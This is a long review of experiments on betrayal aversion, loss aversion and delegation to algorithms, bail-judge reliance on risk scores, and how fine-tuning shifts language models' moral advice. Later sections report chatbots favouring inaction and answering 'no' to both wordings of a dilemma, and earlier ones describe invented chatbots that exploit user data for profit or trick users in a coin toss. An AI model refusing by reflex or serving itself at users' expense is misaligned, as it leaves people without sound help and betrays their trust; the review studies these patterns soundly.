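To test these ideas, the researchers recruited 275 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had them join a Zoom call. Participants received $5 worth of points and played 40 rounds of an investment game with a single risky asset. The market switched between good and bad states, and was more likely to stay in its current state than to change.

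In each round, participants could decide how much to invest or let an adviser decide. Those who chose the adviser went straight to the results, so they were delegating the decision rather than getting advice. For some, the adviser was an algorithm that estimated from past returns whether the market was in a good state. For others, it was Brandon, an MBA student who appeared on the call in professional dress. Brandon submitted the algorithm's recommendations, so both advisers followed the same rule. In a simulation using pilot data, that rule earned 65 percent more than people did investing for themselves.

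For the first ten rounds, the only difference between groups was the type of adviser. Participants used the algorithm 56.9 percent of the time and Brandon 55.6 percent. The researchers then introduced one of three conditions for the other 30 rounds:

- In the control condition, they added no warning.
- In the error condition, they warned that the adviser occasionally made accidental errors.
- In the betrayal condition, they warned that the adviser earned money according to how often it invested, and would occasionally over-invest on purpose even when it was not confident that the market was good.

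Both warnings said that the problem increased participants' risk and accounted for a small share of past losses. The error condition therefore shows how people react to a less reliable adviser with no selfish motive.

| | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Use with no warning | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Use after error warning | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Use after betrayal warning | 29.1% | 46.2% |
| Would feel betrayed by a loss, no warning (1–5) | 2.74 | 3.13 |
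| Would feel betrayed by a loss, after error warning (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.16 |
| Would feel betrayed by a loss, after betrayal warning (1–5) | 3.55 | 2.85 |

The betrayal warning reduced use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points, or about a third. The error warning had no effect on use of the human adviser, which suggests that participants objected to Brandon's motive and not just to worse results. Neither warning reliably changed how often people used the algorithm. The first and third predictions held, but the second did not. In *Dungeon Tacos in Dunne Hall*, a Mendoza College of Business profile of him, Kormylo says he had expected people to feel betrayed by algorithms even though algorithms can't intend to betray anyone.

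Avoiding the human adviser lowered participants' earnings. Those warned that Brandon might betray them earned $2.15 less than the $10.29 average for his control group, a drop of about 20 percent. The published abstract gives the same percentage and reports no loss of earnings with the algorithm.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 123 Virginia Tech students and a different human adviser, but without the error condition. The university's economics laboratory forbids deceiving participants, so these students had more reason to believe the warning. The warning reduced use of the human adviser by 12 percentage points, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It again did not reliably change use of the algorithm. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

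### How solid is the result?

The claim that people showed "no betrayal aversion" toward the algorithm is stronger than the data allow. Each of the six groups in the main experiment had only 42 to 51 participants. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the effect of the betrayal warning on use of the algorithm could have been anywhere from a decrease of 8 percentage points to an increase of 19. The estimated difference in betrayal aversion between the human and the algorithm is also imprecise. It was 21.5 points in the basic analysis and 17.8 after adjusting for participants' demographics, and the adjusted figure narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

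The evidence that participants earned less is weaker still. The $2.15 drop in the main experiment was not quite significant. Participants warned about Brandon's accidental errors also earned $1.50 less than the control group, although they used him just as often. That difference could easily be chance, but it shows how much earnings varied for reasons unrelated to avoiding the adviser. The evidence is stronger in the student experiment, where earnings dropped by a significant $2.13.

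Use of the algorithm seemed to dip just after the betrayal warning and recover within about ten rounds, while use of the human adviser stayed low. Kormylo interprets this as a brief aversion to the algorithm. If that is right, experience with the algorithm may have reassured people. Someone who asks a chatbot about a single moral dilemma gets no such experience, so they might react more like participants did just after the warning.

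Participants may also have had a practical reason to avoid a human with a conflict of interest. They may have suspected that a man who admits he sometimes puts himself first does so more often than he admits, but assumed that a program would do only what the warning described. Participants who thought this way would have avoided Brandon because they expected worse results, even if the thought of being betrayed didn't upset them. The error condition can't rule this out, because an adviser who admits to honest mistakes gives people no reason to suspect that he is hiding others. Participants' answers about feeling betrayed favour the emotional explanation, but they gave those answers after the game and may have been justifying their choices.

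The biggest limitation is that the two advisers differed in more than whether they were human. Participants met Brandon on the call and saw a video of him before each decision, while the algorithm was an animated graphic. Kormylo acknowledges that this social contact may have increased both trust and the fear of betrayal. Participants might have been less averse to a human adviser they never saw and more averse to an algorithm with a face and a name.

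The airbag study is still hard to reconcile with these results. Kormylo suggests that people may feel betrayed by machines only when their physical safety is at stake. But a faulty airbag has no selfish motive, so its closest equivalent in the investment game is the accidental error, which didn't deter people from either adviser. The two studies may therefore be measuring different things. The published article, *Till Tech Do Us Part*, cites research on how people perceive minds that the dissertation doesn't, so the researchers may since have revised their explanation.

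### A machine that copies people

Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, compared trust in a human with trust in a machine that returned money with the same probability as humans did. Participants trusted the human less. Their beliefs about how others would behave and their attitudes to ambiguity (risks with unknown odds) did not change between human and machine, and the difference in trust remained after the researchers controlled for both.

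This makes it less likely that people avoid human partners only because they expect worse treatment, the main alternative explanation that the investment experiment left open. Software that reads emotions from facial expressions also detected more anger toward the human partners while participants were deciding. That fits the idea that betrayal is emotionally painful, though the software measures feelings only indirectly.

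The machine in this game had no interests and gave no advice, which made it more like Bohnet and Zeckhauser's urn than a chatbot. The result therefore mainly confirms that people mind a bad outcome less when no one chose it for them.

### Can a chatbot betray its user?

Irlenbusch distinguishes relying on something because it has behaved predictably from trusting it, which often involves expecting goodwill. An investment algorithm mostly encourages reliance, whereas a chatbot talks like a person, may remember what users tell it and often expresses concern for them. People who come to expect goodwill from a chatbot may feel more betrayed if it fails them. Kormylo's model is consistent with this, since the harm from betrayal in the model depends partly on the depth of the relationship.

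Some evidence suggests that people see language models as more capable of betrayal than simpler programs. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants played a prisoner's dilemma against computer opponents. Of these participants, 83.3 percent said they condemned betrayal by an agent based on a language model more than betrayal by one that followed fixed rules, partly because the language model's betrayals seemed more deliberate. But this finding measures blame for a betrayal, not reluctance to risk one, and the comparison did not include a human.

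Interviews about a self-interested chatbot point in the other direction. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 people an invented conversation in which a chatbot tells a longtime user that it has been using their chat history to improve its own performance and profitability. Banks designed this as a case of betrayal, but only six people called it bad, six called it good, and 15 had mixed feelings. None described it as disloyal. Those who objected mostly mentioned consent or uncertainty about how the data was used, and some said the user should have known better.

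The same people were much harsher when the chatbot proposed a coin toss for money and won three times in a row. Of the 28, 20 called its behaviour bad, and many described it as trickery or cheating. People may therefore condemn an AI for deceiving them without feeling that it owed them loyalty. However, they were reacting to invented conversations, and using someone's data for profit is different from giving them bad advice for profit.

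The investment experiment comes closer to an AI tuned for its maker's benefit. Participants read a betrayal warning that algorithms like this one are "designed to earn revenue" based on how often they invest. The algorithm was only described this way and did not actually learn to serve a company. Participants kept using it despite the warning. However, the warning did not name a company that would profit, and people who don't feel betrayed by a program might still feel betrayed by the firm behind it. For example, the seller in the laptop case could forgive the chatbot but still be furious with its maker.

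No published experiment appears to have measured betrayal aversion toward a conversational AI that gives moral advice. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a trust game that could be adapted to measure it. Participants decided how many of 100 points to send to a chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. Participants knew that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, but not how it made decisions.

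Someone who sends such a chatbot very little may fear betrayal or may simply expect little back. The same two explanations apply to the games by Dvorak and colleagues, in which people trusted less when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player. To separate the explanations, researchers could ask participants for their minimum acceptable probability with a chatbot, an unseen human and a lottery, all at the same payoffs. Telling some participants that a company had trained the chatbot to favour the company's interests would then show whether knowing this adds to their aversion to betrayal or only lowers their expectations.

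## Loss aversion and the willingness to delegate

Loss aversion, unlike betrayal aversion, does not depend on who or what caused the loss. Someone who weighs losses more heavily than equal gains should mind losing €3 through an algorithm's mistake as much as losing €3 on a coin toss.

Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put this into a formula in *Advances in prospect theory* (1992). Prospect theory is their account of how people choose between risky options. In it, people judge an outcome as a change from a reference point, usually what they already have, and not by how much they end up with. From participants' choices between gambles, Tversky and Kahneman estimated:

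value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent makes each extra euro count slightly less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 measures loss aversion. Gaining €3 has a value of about 2.63, and losing €3 about −5.92. Leaving aside the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities, a person with these values would risk €3 on a coin toss only if they could win about €7.50 or more. Later estimates of the factor are a little lower. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 607 estimates that puts the average between 1.8 and 2.1.

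Loss aversion could affect reliance on AI by two routes:

- **Framing.** The same stakes can look like something to gain or something to lose. A hospital could present an AI that reads scans as a way to restore patients' health or as a way to stop them losing more of it.
- **The recommendation as reference point.** Someone who ignores an AI's advice may compare the result with what the advice would have brought. If they do worse, the difference feels like a loss.

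### Paying for success or charging for failure

Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, tested whether framing can reduce algorithm aversion. In several studies, participants could delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When good performance earned them money, they strongly preferred the human, even if they had seen evidence that the AI did better. When they started with the money and poor performance cost them some of it, they delegated to both at similar rates. The result held for tasks of differing complexity and for different sums.

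When the AI is better, delegating to it and to the human at similar rates is still not ideal, because anyone trying to keep the most money should have chosen the AI more often. The loss frame removed the preference for the human without creating one for the better performer. This doesn't mean that the threat of loss made people more willing to delegate to AI, since the gap could have closed because they became less willing to delegate to the human.

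Bockstedt and Buckman attribute the effect to situational awareness, a term from research on pilots and air traffic controllers. It means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. They provide evidence that the loss frame increases it. Presumably people who might lose money pay closer attention to how well each assistant performs and rely less on first impressions. This explanation goes beyond the formula, which accounts for people feeling losses more strongly but not for their paying closer attention.

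Bizer and colleagues also hoped that loss aversion would make people more willing to use an algorithm, but found the opposite. In 2024, 200 students at Ostfalia University in Germany worked through 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half earned €5, paid as a banknote, and then faced an investment that could lose them €3. The other half earned €2 and faced an investment that could gain them €3. Each student chose whether a robo-advisor (investment software) or a human capital market expert would make the investment decision.

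| | Threat of loss | Chance of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the coding task | €5 | €2 |
| Odds with the robo-advisor | 30% chance of losing €3 | 70% chance of gaining €3 |
| Odds with the human expert | 40% chance of losing €3 | 60% chance of gaining €3 |
| Average final pay with the robo-advisor | €4.10 | €4.10 |
| Average final pay with the human expert | €3.80 | €3.80 |
| Share who chose the human expert | 23% | 9% |

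Everyone finished with either €2 or €5, and the robo-advisor always offered the better chance of €5, so it was the right choice for anyone who wanted more money, however they felt about risk. Students who chose the human showed algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

More than twice as many students chose the human when they faced a loss as when they faced a gain. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true difference between the two groups at between 4 and 24 percentage points. Bizer and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because loss aversion should make the robo-advisor more attractive. By the formula, its ten-point advantage in the odds is worth about 0.26 when there is €3 to gain and 0.59 when there is €3 to lose. A student whose dislike of algorithms was worth 0.4 would therefore choose the human in the gain group but the robo-advisor in the loss group.

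Their explanation is that losing hard-earned money feels more serious than missing a bonus, and that algorithm aversion grows with the seriousness of a decision, as some of the same researchers found in earlier experiments. This requires people's dislike of the algorithm to grow faster than the stakes. In the example, it would have to rise from 0.4 to more than 0.59. That is possible if people think serious matters call for a human. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports a survey experiment in which participants also tended to choose a human more often as the stakes rose.

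In *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) found across three studies that people preferred delegating to an AI rather than a human, especially when the decision involved losses. They had predicted this from research on social risk (the risk of depending on another person) and on the extra value people place on staying in control. Explaining how the delegate reached its decisions increased delegation to humans but not to AI. Perhaps people worry about a human delegate's intentions, and the explanation reassures them.

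### Why the experiments disagree

In two of these projects, people leaned more towards the AI relative to the human when losses were at stake than when gains were, but the Ostfalia experiment found the opposite. The experiments differ in several ways that could help explain this.

One possible explanation for the different results is how people learned about the delegates. The Ostfalia students knew the exact odds, so they had little to learn by paying closer attention. If a loss frame works mainly by making people more attentive, as Bockstedt and Buckman argue, it could not have helped much there. Any tendency to want a human for serious decisions would have remained. This is the most promising explanation because both teams could be right about the cause of their own result. It is still a guess until someone runs the same task, giving some participants the odds and others only a track record.

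The Ostfalia students also had to delegate the decision. Bockstedt and Buckman, like Candrian and Scherer, studied willingness to delegate, where people can keep the task. The threat of loss may make people keep a decision they would otherwise have given to another person. That would make delegation to humans lower relative to delegation to AI, but the effect wouldn't appear in a study where people have to delegate.

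The human delegates may also have seemed different. Delegating to a person who might be careless or self-serving is a social risk, and people may give that risk more weight when they have something to lose. With the Ostfalia expert, the chance of a loss was fixed at 40 percent, so students had less reason to worry about the expert's motives.

Starting preferences also matter, but they explain less. In the Ostfalia gain group, 91 percent had already chosen the robo-advisor, so there was very little aversion that a loss frame could reduce. This limit could hide a benefit of the loss frame, but it could not produce the increase in aversion that the researchers found. The size of the stakes alone is also an unlikely explanation, since Bockstedt and Buckman obtained their result with different sums.

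Results from other studies are mixed. Bizer and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which the difference between gains and losses affected trust in a human's recommendation but not in an algorithm's. This suggests that framing may mostly affect how people see the human. Bockstedt and Buckman found a strong preference for humans under gains, but Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found the opposite preference when people could earn money by deciding well.

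### Losses that fall on somebody else

None of these framing experiments involved a moral task. In the Ostfalia experiment, students risked their own money, and the delegate with the better odds was the better choice. A moral decision often puts someone else's money, health or freedom at risk, and people may be less loss averse on another person's behalf. *Delegation Decisions in Finance* cites a 2016 paper by Andersson and colleagues titled *Deciding for others reduces loss aversion*.

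The closest moral test is the donation experiment by Hüholt and Szech, where any loss fell on charities. Asking people which donation to destroy, rather than which to make, did not reliably change how many delegated. But so few delegated that the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

In the puzzle experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines*, a wrong answer cost another participant a payment. People delegated more if they were more risk-averse or thought they had made many mistakes. They seem to have been trying to get the other person paid, using whichever delegate they had. The experiment does not test loss framing, because the other person missed a bonus rather than losing money they already held.

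No published experiment appears to have compared a human delegate with an AI while varying whether a third party stood to gain or lose. The Ostfalia design could make this comparison if the €5 banknote belonged to another student.

### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

Loss aversion might also affect what people do after an algorithm has made a recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this mathematically, using the example of a judge who must decide whether to jail a defendant before trial or release them on bail.

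The model works as follows:

1. An algorithm recommends jail or release. It may draw on patterns in past cases that the judge can't see.
2. The judge combines the recommendation with other information, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, and estimates the risk that the defendant will commit a crime or fail to appear.
3. Both kinds of error are costly. The judge may jail someone who would have caused no trouble, or release someone who does.
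4. A judge who overrules the algorithm and turns out to be wrong suffers an additional personal cost. A judge who makes the same error while following the algorithm does not.
5. The judge chooses whichever decision has the lower expected cost, including that personal cost.

Suppose that jailing a harmless defendant does 1 unit of harm and a bad release does 4. These numbers are only for illustration. Without the personal cost, the judge should release the defendant when

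risk × 4 ≤ (1 − risk) × 1

which means when the risk is 20 percent or less.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion can produce the personal cost. The reference point is now the result that the judge would have got by following the recommendation. If the algorithm recommended jail and the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, jail would have avoided all 4 units of harm. The judge experiences those 4 units as a loss and multiplies them by the loss aversion factor. With Tversky and Kahneman's factor of 2.25, they feel like 9. If the defendant behaves well, the judge has avoided 1 unit of harm, but this counts as a gain and stays at 1. The judge therefore releases only when

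risk × 9 ≤ (1 − risk) × 1

which lowers the limit to 10 percent.

A recommendation to release has the opposite effect. Jailing a harmless defendant now goes against the advice, so that error feels like 2.25 units instead of 1, and the judge will release anyone whose risk is 36 percent or lower.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Highest risk at which the judge releases | Defendant with a 15% risk | Defendant with a 30% risk |
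|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Released | Jailed |
| Jail | 10% | Jailed | Jailed |
| Release | 36% | Released | Released |

For the defendant with a 15 percent risk, release has an expected loss of 0.60 units (0.15 × 4) and jail 0.85 (0.85 × 1). Release is the better decision, but a judge advised to jail this defendant will do so. At a 30 percent risk, jail has an expected loss of 0.70 and release 1.20, yet a judge advised to release will release. Both errors are over-reliance, because the judge follows advice that is worse by their own best estimate.

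This judge thinks the algorithm is wrong about the defendant but does not act on that view because the potential loss from doing so seems too great. The judge does not trust the algorithm too much, since the 15 and 30 percent estimates already reflect everything the judge learned from the recommendation. Asking how much the judge trusts the algorithm would therefore not reveal the problem, and teaching the judge about the algorithm's weaknesses might not solve it.

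McLaughlin and Spiess prove that judges follow recommendations more often when they face a larger personal penalty for wrongly overriding them. They also prove that, if judges otherwise share the designer's goals, a larger penalty can only make decisions worse or leave them unchanged. A judge who is certain about a defendant ignores the penalty because there is no chance of error. The distortion tends to be greater in uncertain cases. If the judge knows much more than the algorithm, a recommendation can be worse than none because it stops the judge from using that knowledge.

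The researchers therefore suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation. Saying "don't know" in borderline cases leaves judges free to use what they have learned in court. If judges normally see a full risk score, hiding scores in the middle range also deprives them of information, but in the researchers' model the gain can outweigh this loss. However, pressure to follow the algorithm may improve the decisions of judges whose own priorities are poor, such as those who are much harsher than the law intends.

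### What bail judges do

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a policy change in Kentucky to study recommendations separately from the predictions behind them. Judges in the state already received an algorithm's prediction of whether each defendant would be rearrested or miss court. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to set money bail, which a defendant must pay before leaving jail, if the predicted risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same.

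Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 50 percent. Part of that rise occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which Albright estimates they had previously used in only about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Albright also looked at people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a prediction, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

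These were real decisions about other people's freedom, so they are far better evidence about moral choices than the investment games. They also support the model's central claim that a recommendation can change decisions without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. But they don't show that loss aversion is the reason. In Albright's explanation, a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a bad result from the judge to whoever designed the recommendation. In the example above, if a release recommendation halved the judge's penalty for a bad release from 4 to 2, the judge would release anyone with a risk of up to 33 percent, which is close to the 36 percent limit that loss aversion gave.

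Shared blame seems the better explanation for Kentucky. On the loss aversion account, a lenient recommendation influences judges by making it more painful to detain someone wrongly. But judges rarely discover that error, because nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved outside. A crime committed after release is visible, and the recommendation lets the judge share some of the blame for it. McLaughlin and Spiess recognise this asymmetry and suggest that fear of audits or public backlash could also make an error worse for the judge.

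*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial barely changed. This timing fits fear of public blame better than a private dislike of losses, which would not obviously change with the election calendar.

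Judges can also overrule algorithms too often, however. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. For most, the overrides were no better than random. In the model, over-reliance is harmful because it wastes what judges know. If judges' departures from the algorithm mostly reflect error or prejudice, discouraging them could do some good.

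The judges were also using risk scores, not asking a chatbot what was right. Someone who privately ignores a chatbot's moral advice faces no audit and no voters, so most of the fear of blame should disappear, though they could still regret ignoring it if things went badly. In experiments by Landes and colleagues, a recommendation with neutral padding swayed people about as much as one with good reasons. That would fit a fear of regret, but the participants faced no consequences that could prove them wrong. To isolate loss aversion, researchers could give people private advice on a decision with real effects on someone else, show them the result and vary whether anyone else knows what the AI recommended.

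## How fine-tuning changes a model's moral recommendations

A language model's recommendations in moral dilemmas depend partly on what its developers rewarded during fine-tuning. Researchers have studied this by fine-tuning models to follow a formula from economics or to match the decisions of a group of people. They have also compared a company's chat model with the same model before chat training. These studies cover the models' answers but not what users do with them.

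### The training objective

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair prompts with chosen answers and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Call the prompt x, the tokens of the chosen answer y₁, y₂ and so on, and the parameters θ. Training looks for the θ that makes this loss as small as possible:

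loss(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability the model gives to the next token of a chosen answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. The sum runs over every token of every chosen answer. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and less probable tokens add more.

Suppose the prompt describes two patients who need the same kidney, and the chosen answer is "A". A model that gives "A" a probability of 40 percent has a loss of 0.92 on this example, and raising the probability to 70 percent reduces the loss to 0.36. If many people answered the same question and 70 percent of them chose "A", the loss is lowest when the model also gives "A" a probability of 70 percent. The formula has no term for right or wrong, so the model learns whatever pattern the chosen answers share.

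Preference training relies on raters' choices between replies. *Technological folie à deux* points out that people's biases can therefore enter a chatbot twice, through the pretraining text and through the later examples and ratings.

### A self-interested model and a moral one

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o into two agents. One maximises its own expected payoff. The other maximises

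(1 − k) × own payoff + k × own payoff if everyone acted the same way

The second term comes from Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow, and k is the weight it gets. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The moral agent then compares these values:

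| The other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3(1 − k) + 3k = 3 | 5(1 − k) + 1k = 5 − 4k | k is above 1/2 |
| Defects | 0(1 − k) + 3k = 3k | 1(1 − k) + 1k = 1 | k is above 1/3 |

Cooperating with a defector requires less moral weight than cooperating with a cooperator, because defecting gains only 1 point against a defector but 2 against a cooperator. Someone who returns favours would cooperate more readily with a cooperator, so "moral" here refers to one particular theory of morality.

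Lu and colleagues set k to 0.5 and wrote 400 training examples for each agent. The examples used varying payoffs in a version of the game where the second player sees the first player's move. A program calculated the best answer under each formula, so nobody had to judge what was moral. In one example, the self-interested player expects 47.16 points from cooperating first and 43.72 from defecting first. The best answer for that player is to cooperate when moving first but always defect when moving second.

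| | People | Standard GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperated after the other player cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperated after the other player defected | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |

The self-interested training had an obvious effect. The moral training hardly changed the averages, because standard GPT-4o already cooperated almost every time, but it did make the model respond to payoffs. In one game, mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 90 and left the other with 10. When the other player cooperated first, standard GPT-4o cooperated in return 90 percent of the time, and the moral version only 32 percent. The moral version's behavior fits the formula better, because if both players followed the rule "cooperate first, defect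 second", each would average 50 points instead of 45.

A system instruction did not have the same effect as fine-tuning. When Lu and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to be self-interested or moral, it cooperated at high rates either way and did not adjust to payoffs as the formulas require. Unlike the training examples, the instruction included no worked calculations, so a more detailed one might have worked better.

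The self-interested training also carried over poorly to the ultimatum game, where the tuned model turned down an offer of 15 points in all 50 runs, although refusing left it with only 10. A self-interested player would accept, as 81 percent of people did. The model had apparently learned a pattern from one game rather than a general tendency to favor its own payoff.

### Answers about self-driving cars

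Lu and colleagues then gave the models dilemmas from a 2016 study of human attitudes, in which a self-driving car must kill either its passengers or a group of pedestrians. Fine-tuning made no difference when the choice was between one passenger and ten pedestrians. All three versions of GPT-4o called it moral to sacrifice the passenger in all 200 runs, and between 74 and 79 percent of people gave the same answer.

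It did make a difference when the questions became more personal. The models had to imagine riding with a family member or a co-worker while 20 pedestrians were in danger, and say how likely they would be to buy each type of car, from 0 to 100:

| Type of car and companion | People | Standard GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | about 27 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 65.9 |
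| Saves the most lives, co-worker | about 37 | 71.4 | 87.5 | 67.0 |
| Protects its passengers, family member | 46.4 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Protects its passengers, co-worker | 41.3 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The researchers conclude that the self-interested version responds to personal stakes, while the moral version applies the same rule to everyone. The moral version's answers fit this description, but standard GPT-4o was almost as even-handed, so fine-tuning contributed little. The self-interested version's answers are harder to explain, because a self-interested buyer with family on board should want the protective car, yet this version rejected both cars and gave the protective one a 0.

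The average of 20 is also misleading. The published spread matches a model that answered 100 in a fifth of the runs and 0 in the rest. In that case, a user who asked once would get one of the two extremes at random.

These answers were about what the model itself would buy, not advice to a buyer. OpenAI had already fine-tuned "standard" GPT-4o, so it is not a neutral baseline, and its stated willingness to sacrifice passengers may come from that earlier training.

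### Learning from people who disagree

People often disagree where a formula would give one best answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) studied choices between two patients who differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. In a set of 14 such choices, 17.3 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 percent for eight language models. If a model gives the majority view every time, its users can't tell from its answers that many people would have chosen the other patient.

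The researchers fine-tuned four smaller open models on the decisions of 132 people, each of whom had made 40 choices. They trained the models on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in total, and tested them on the remaining ten. The training used the objective above, with the person's decision as the chosen answer. In one version of the data, people had to choose between the patients, and in another they could also flip a coin.

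| Model | Correct predictions, two options | Correct predictions, with coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% before, 69.3% after | 40.9% before, 57.4% after |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% before, 73.6% after | 45.9% before, 59.4% after |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% before, 76.7% after | 45.2% before, 65.8% after |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% before, 72.1% after | 41.4% before, 56.4% after |

Before fine-tuning, the models predicted people's choices between two patients only slightly better than chance. Afterwards, they did much better. They chose the lighter drinker far more often than before and the patient with fewer dependants less often, and both changes brought them closer to people's choices.

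A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, reached 77.6 percent on the same two-option task with no background knowledge of illness or families. The models' scores therefore don't show that they had learned to reason about who deserves a kidney. A few thousand examples were enough for a language model to learn how much weight these people gave to three facts.

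Fine-tuning also introduced indecision, as none of the models flipped a coin before it and all of them did so in a substantial share of cases afterwards. But more than 60 percent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to be indecisive without learning which cases call for it.

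That test may be too strict. If 20 percent of people flip a coin over a particular pair of patients, a model that also flips 20 percent of the time for that pair matches the overall rate but will still miss 80 percent of the individual flips. Comparing the rates for each pair would be a fairer test of whether the model tends to flip a coin in the same cases as people.

### A lean towards inaction and towards "no"

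Chat training may teach commercial chatbots a position on moral dilemmas, even though developers don't usually set out to do so. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing.

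The two tendencies could reinforce each other. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, for example by quitting a job, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

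A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant acting or not acting, so their advice could reverse with the wording. For example, if someone is on an important call when their roommate needs help, a model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Do you leave the call?" and "Do you stay on the call?" A model that merely prefers inaction should answer "yes" to the second question. A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The gap between the two wordings there was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models, as 404 Media reports.

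To find the source, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes the comparison, which involved three versions of Llama 3.1:

- The pretrained version, with no fine-tuning, did not show the strong biases.
- The version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both.
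- Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not show them.

Centaur is the most informative of the three because it suggests that the biases come from what chat training rewards, not from fine-tuning in general. Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's replies is not enough to detect such biases. One likely reason is that a rater sees only one wording of a question at a time. "No, don't leave the call" and "no, don't stay" can each look sensible, so a rater would have to see both to notice the contradiction.

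However, the comparison covers only one model family. A pretrained model also has not been trained to answer questions, so its answers may be erratic, and erratic answers can look unbiased on average. Other research gives pretraining a larger role. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) argues that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning then modifies them, but it tested this on only two base models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the internal workings of 14 models, some pretrained only and some fine-tuned. It found that models form moral distinctions during pretraining and that later training rearranges these distinctions.

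People tend to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful but not when it is helpful, a bias known as the Knobe effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found this bias in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, particularly after fine-tuning. These findings are compatible if pretraining provides the basis for a bias and fine-tuning determines how strongly it appears in the answers.

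### More recent models

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first question, the friend waits for permission, and the model must say whether to give it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the model must say whether to intervene. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first case and lets it die in the second, so it has favoured inaction rather than a particular outcome for the deer.

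The rate of such double refusals ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 11 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Gemini had a different fault, answering "yes" to both questions 23 percent of the time.

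These rates overstate how often the problem occurs, because the researchers selected dilemmas on which different moral theories conflict. In a random sample from the full pool of dilemmas, the average fell from about 30 to 17 percent. Inaction also always meant answering "no", so this test, unlike the one by Cheung and colleagues, can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".

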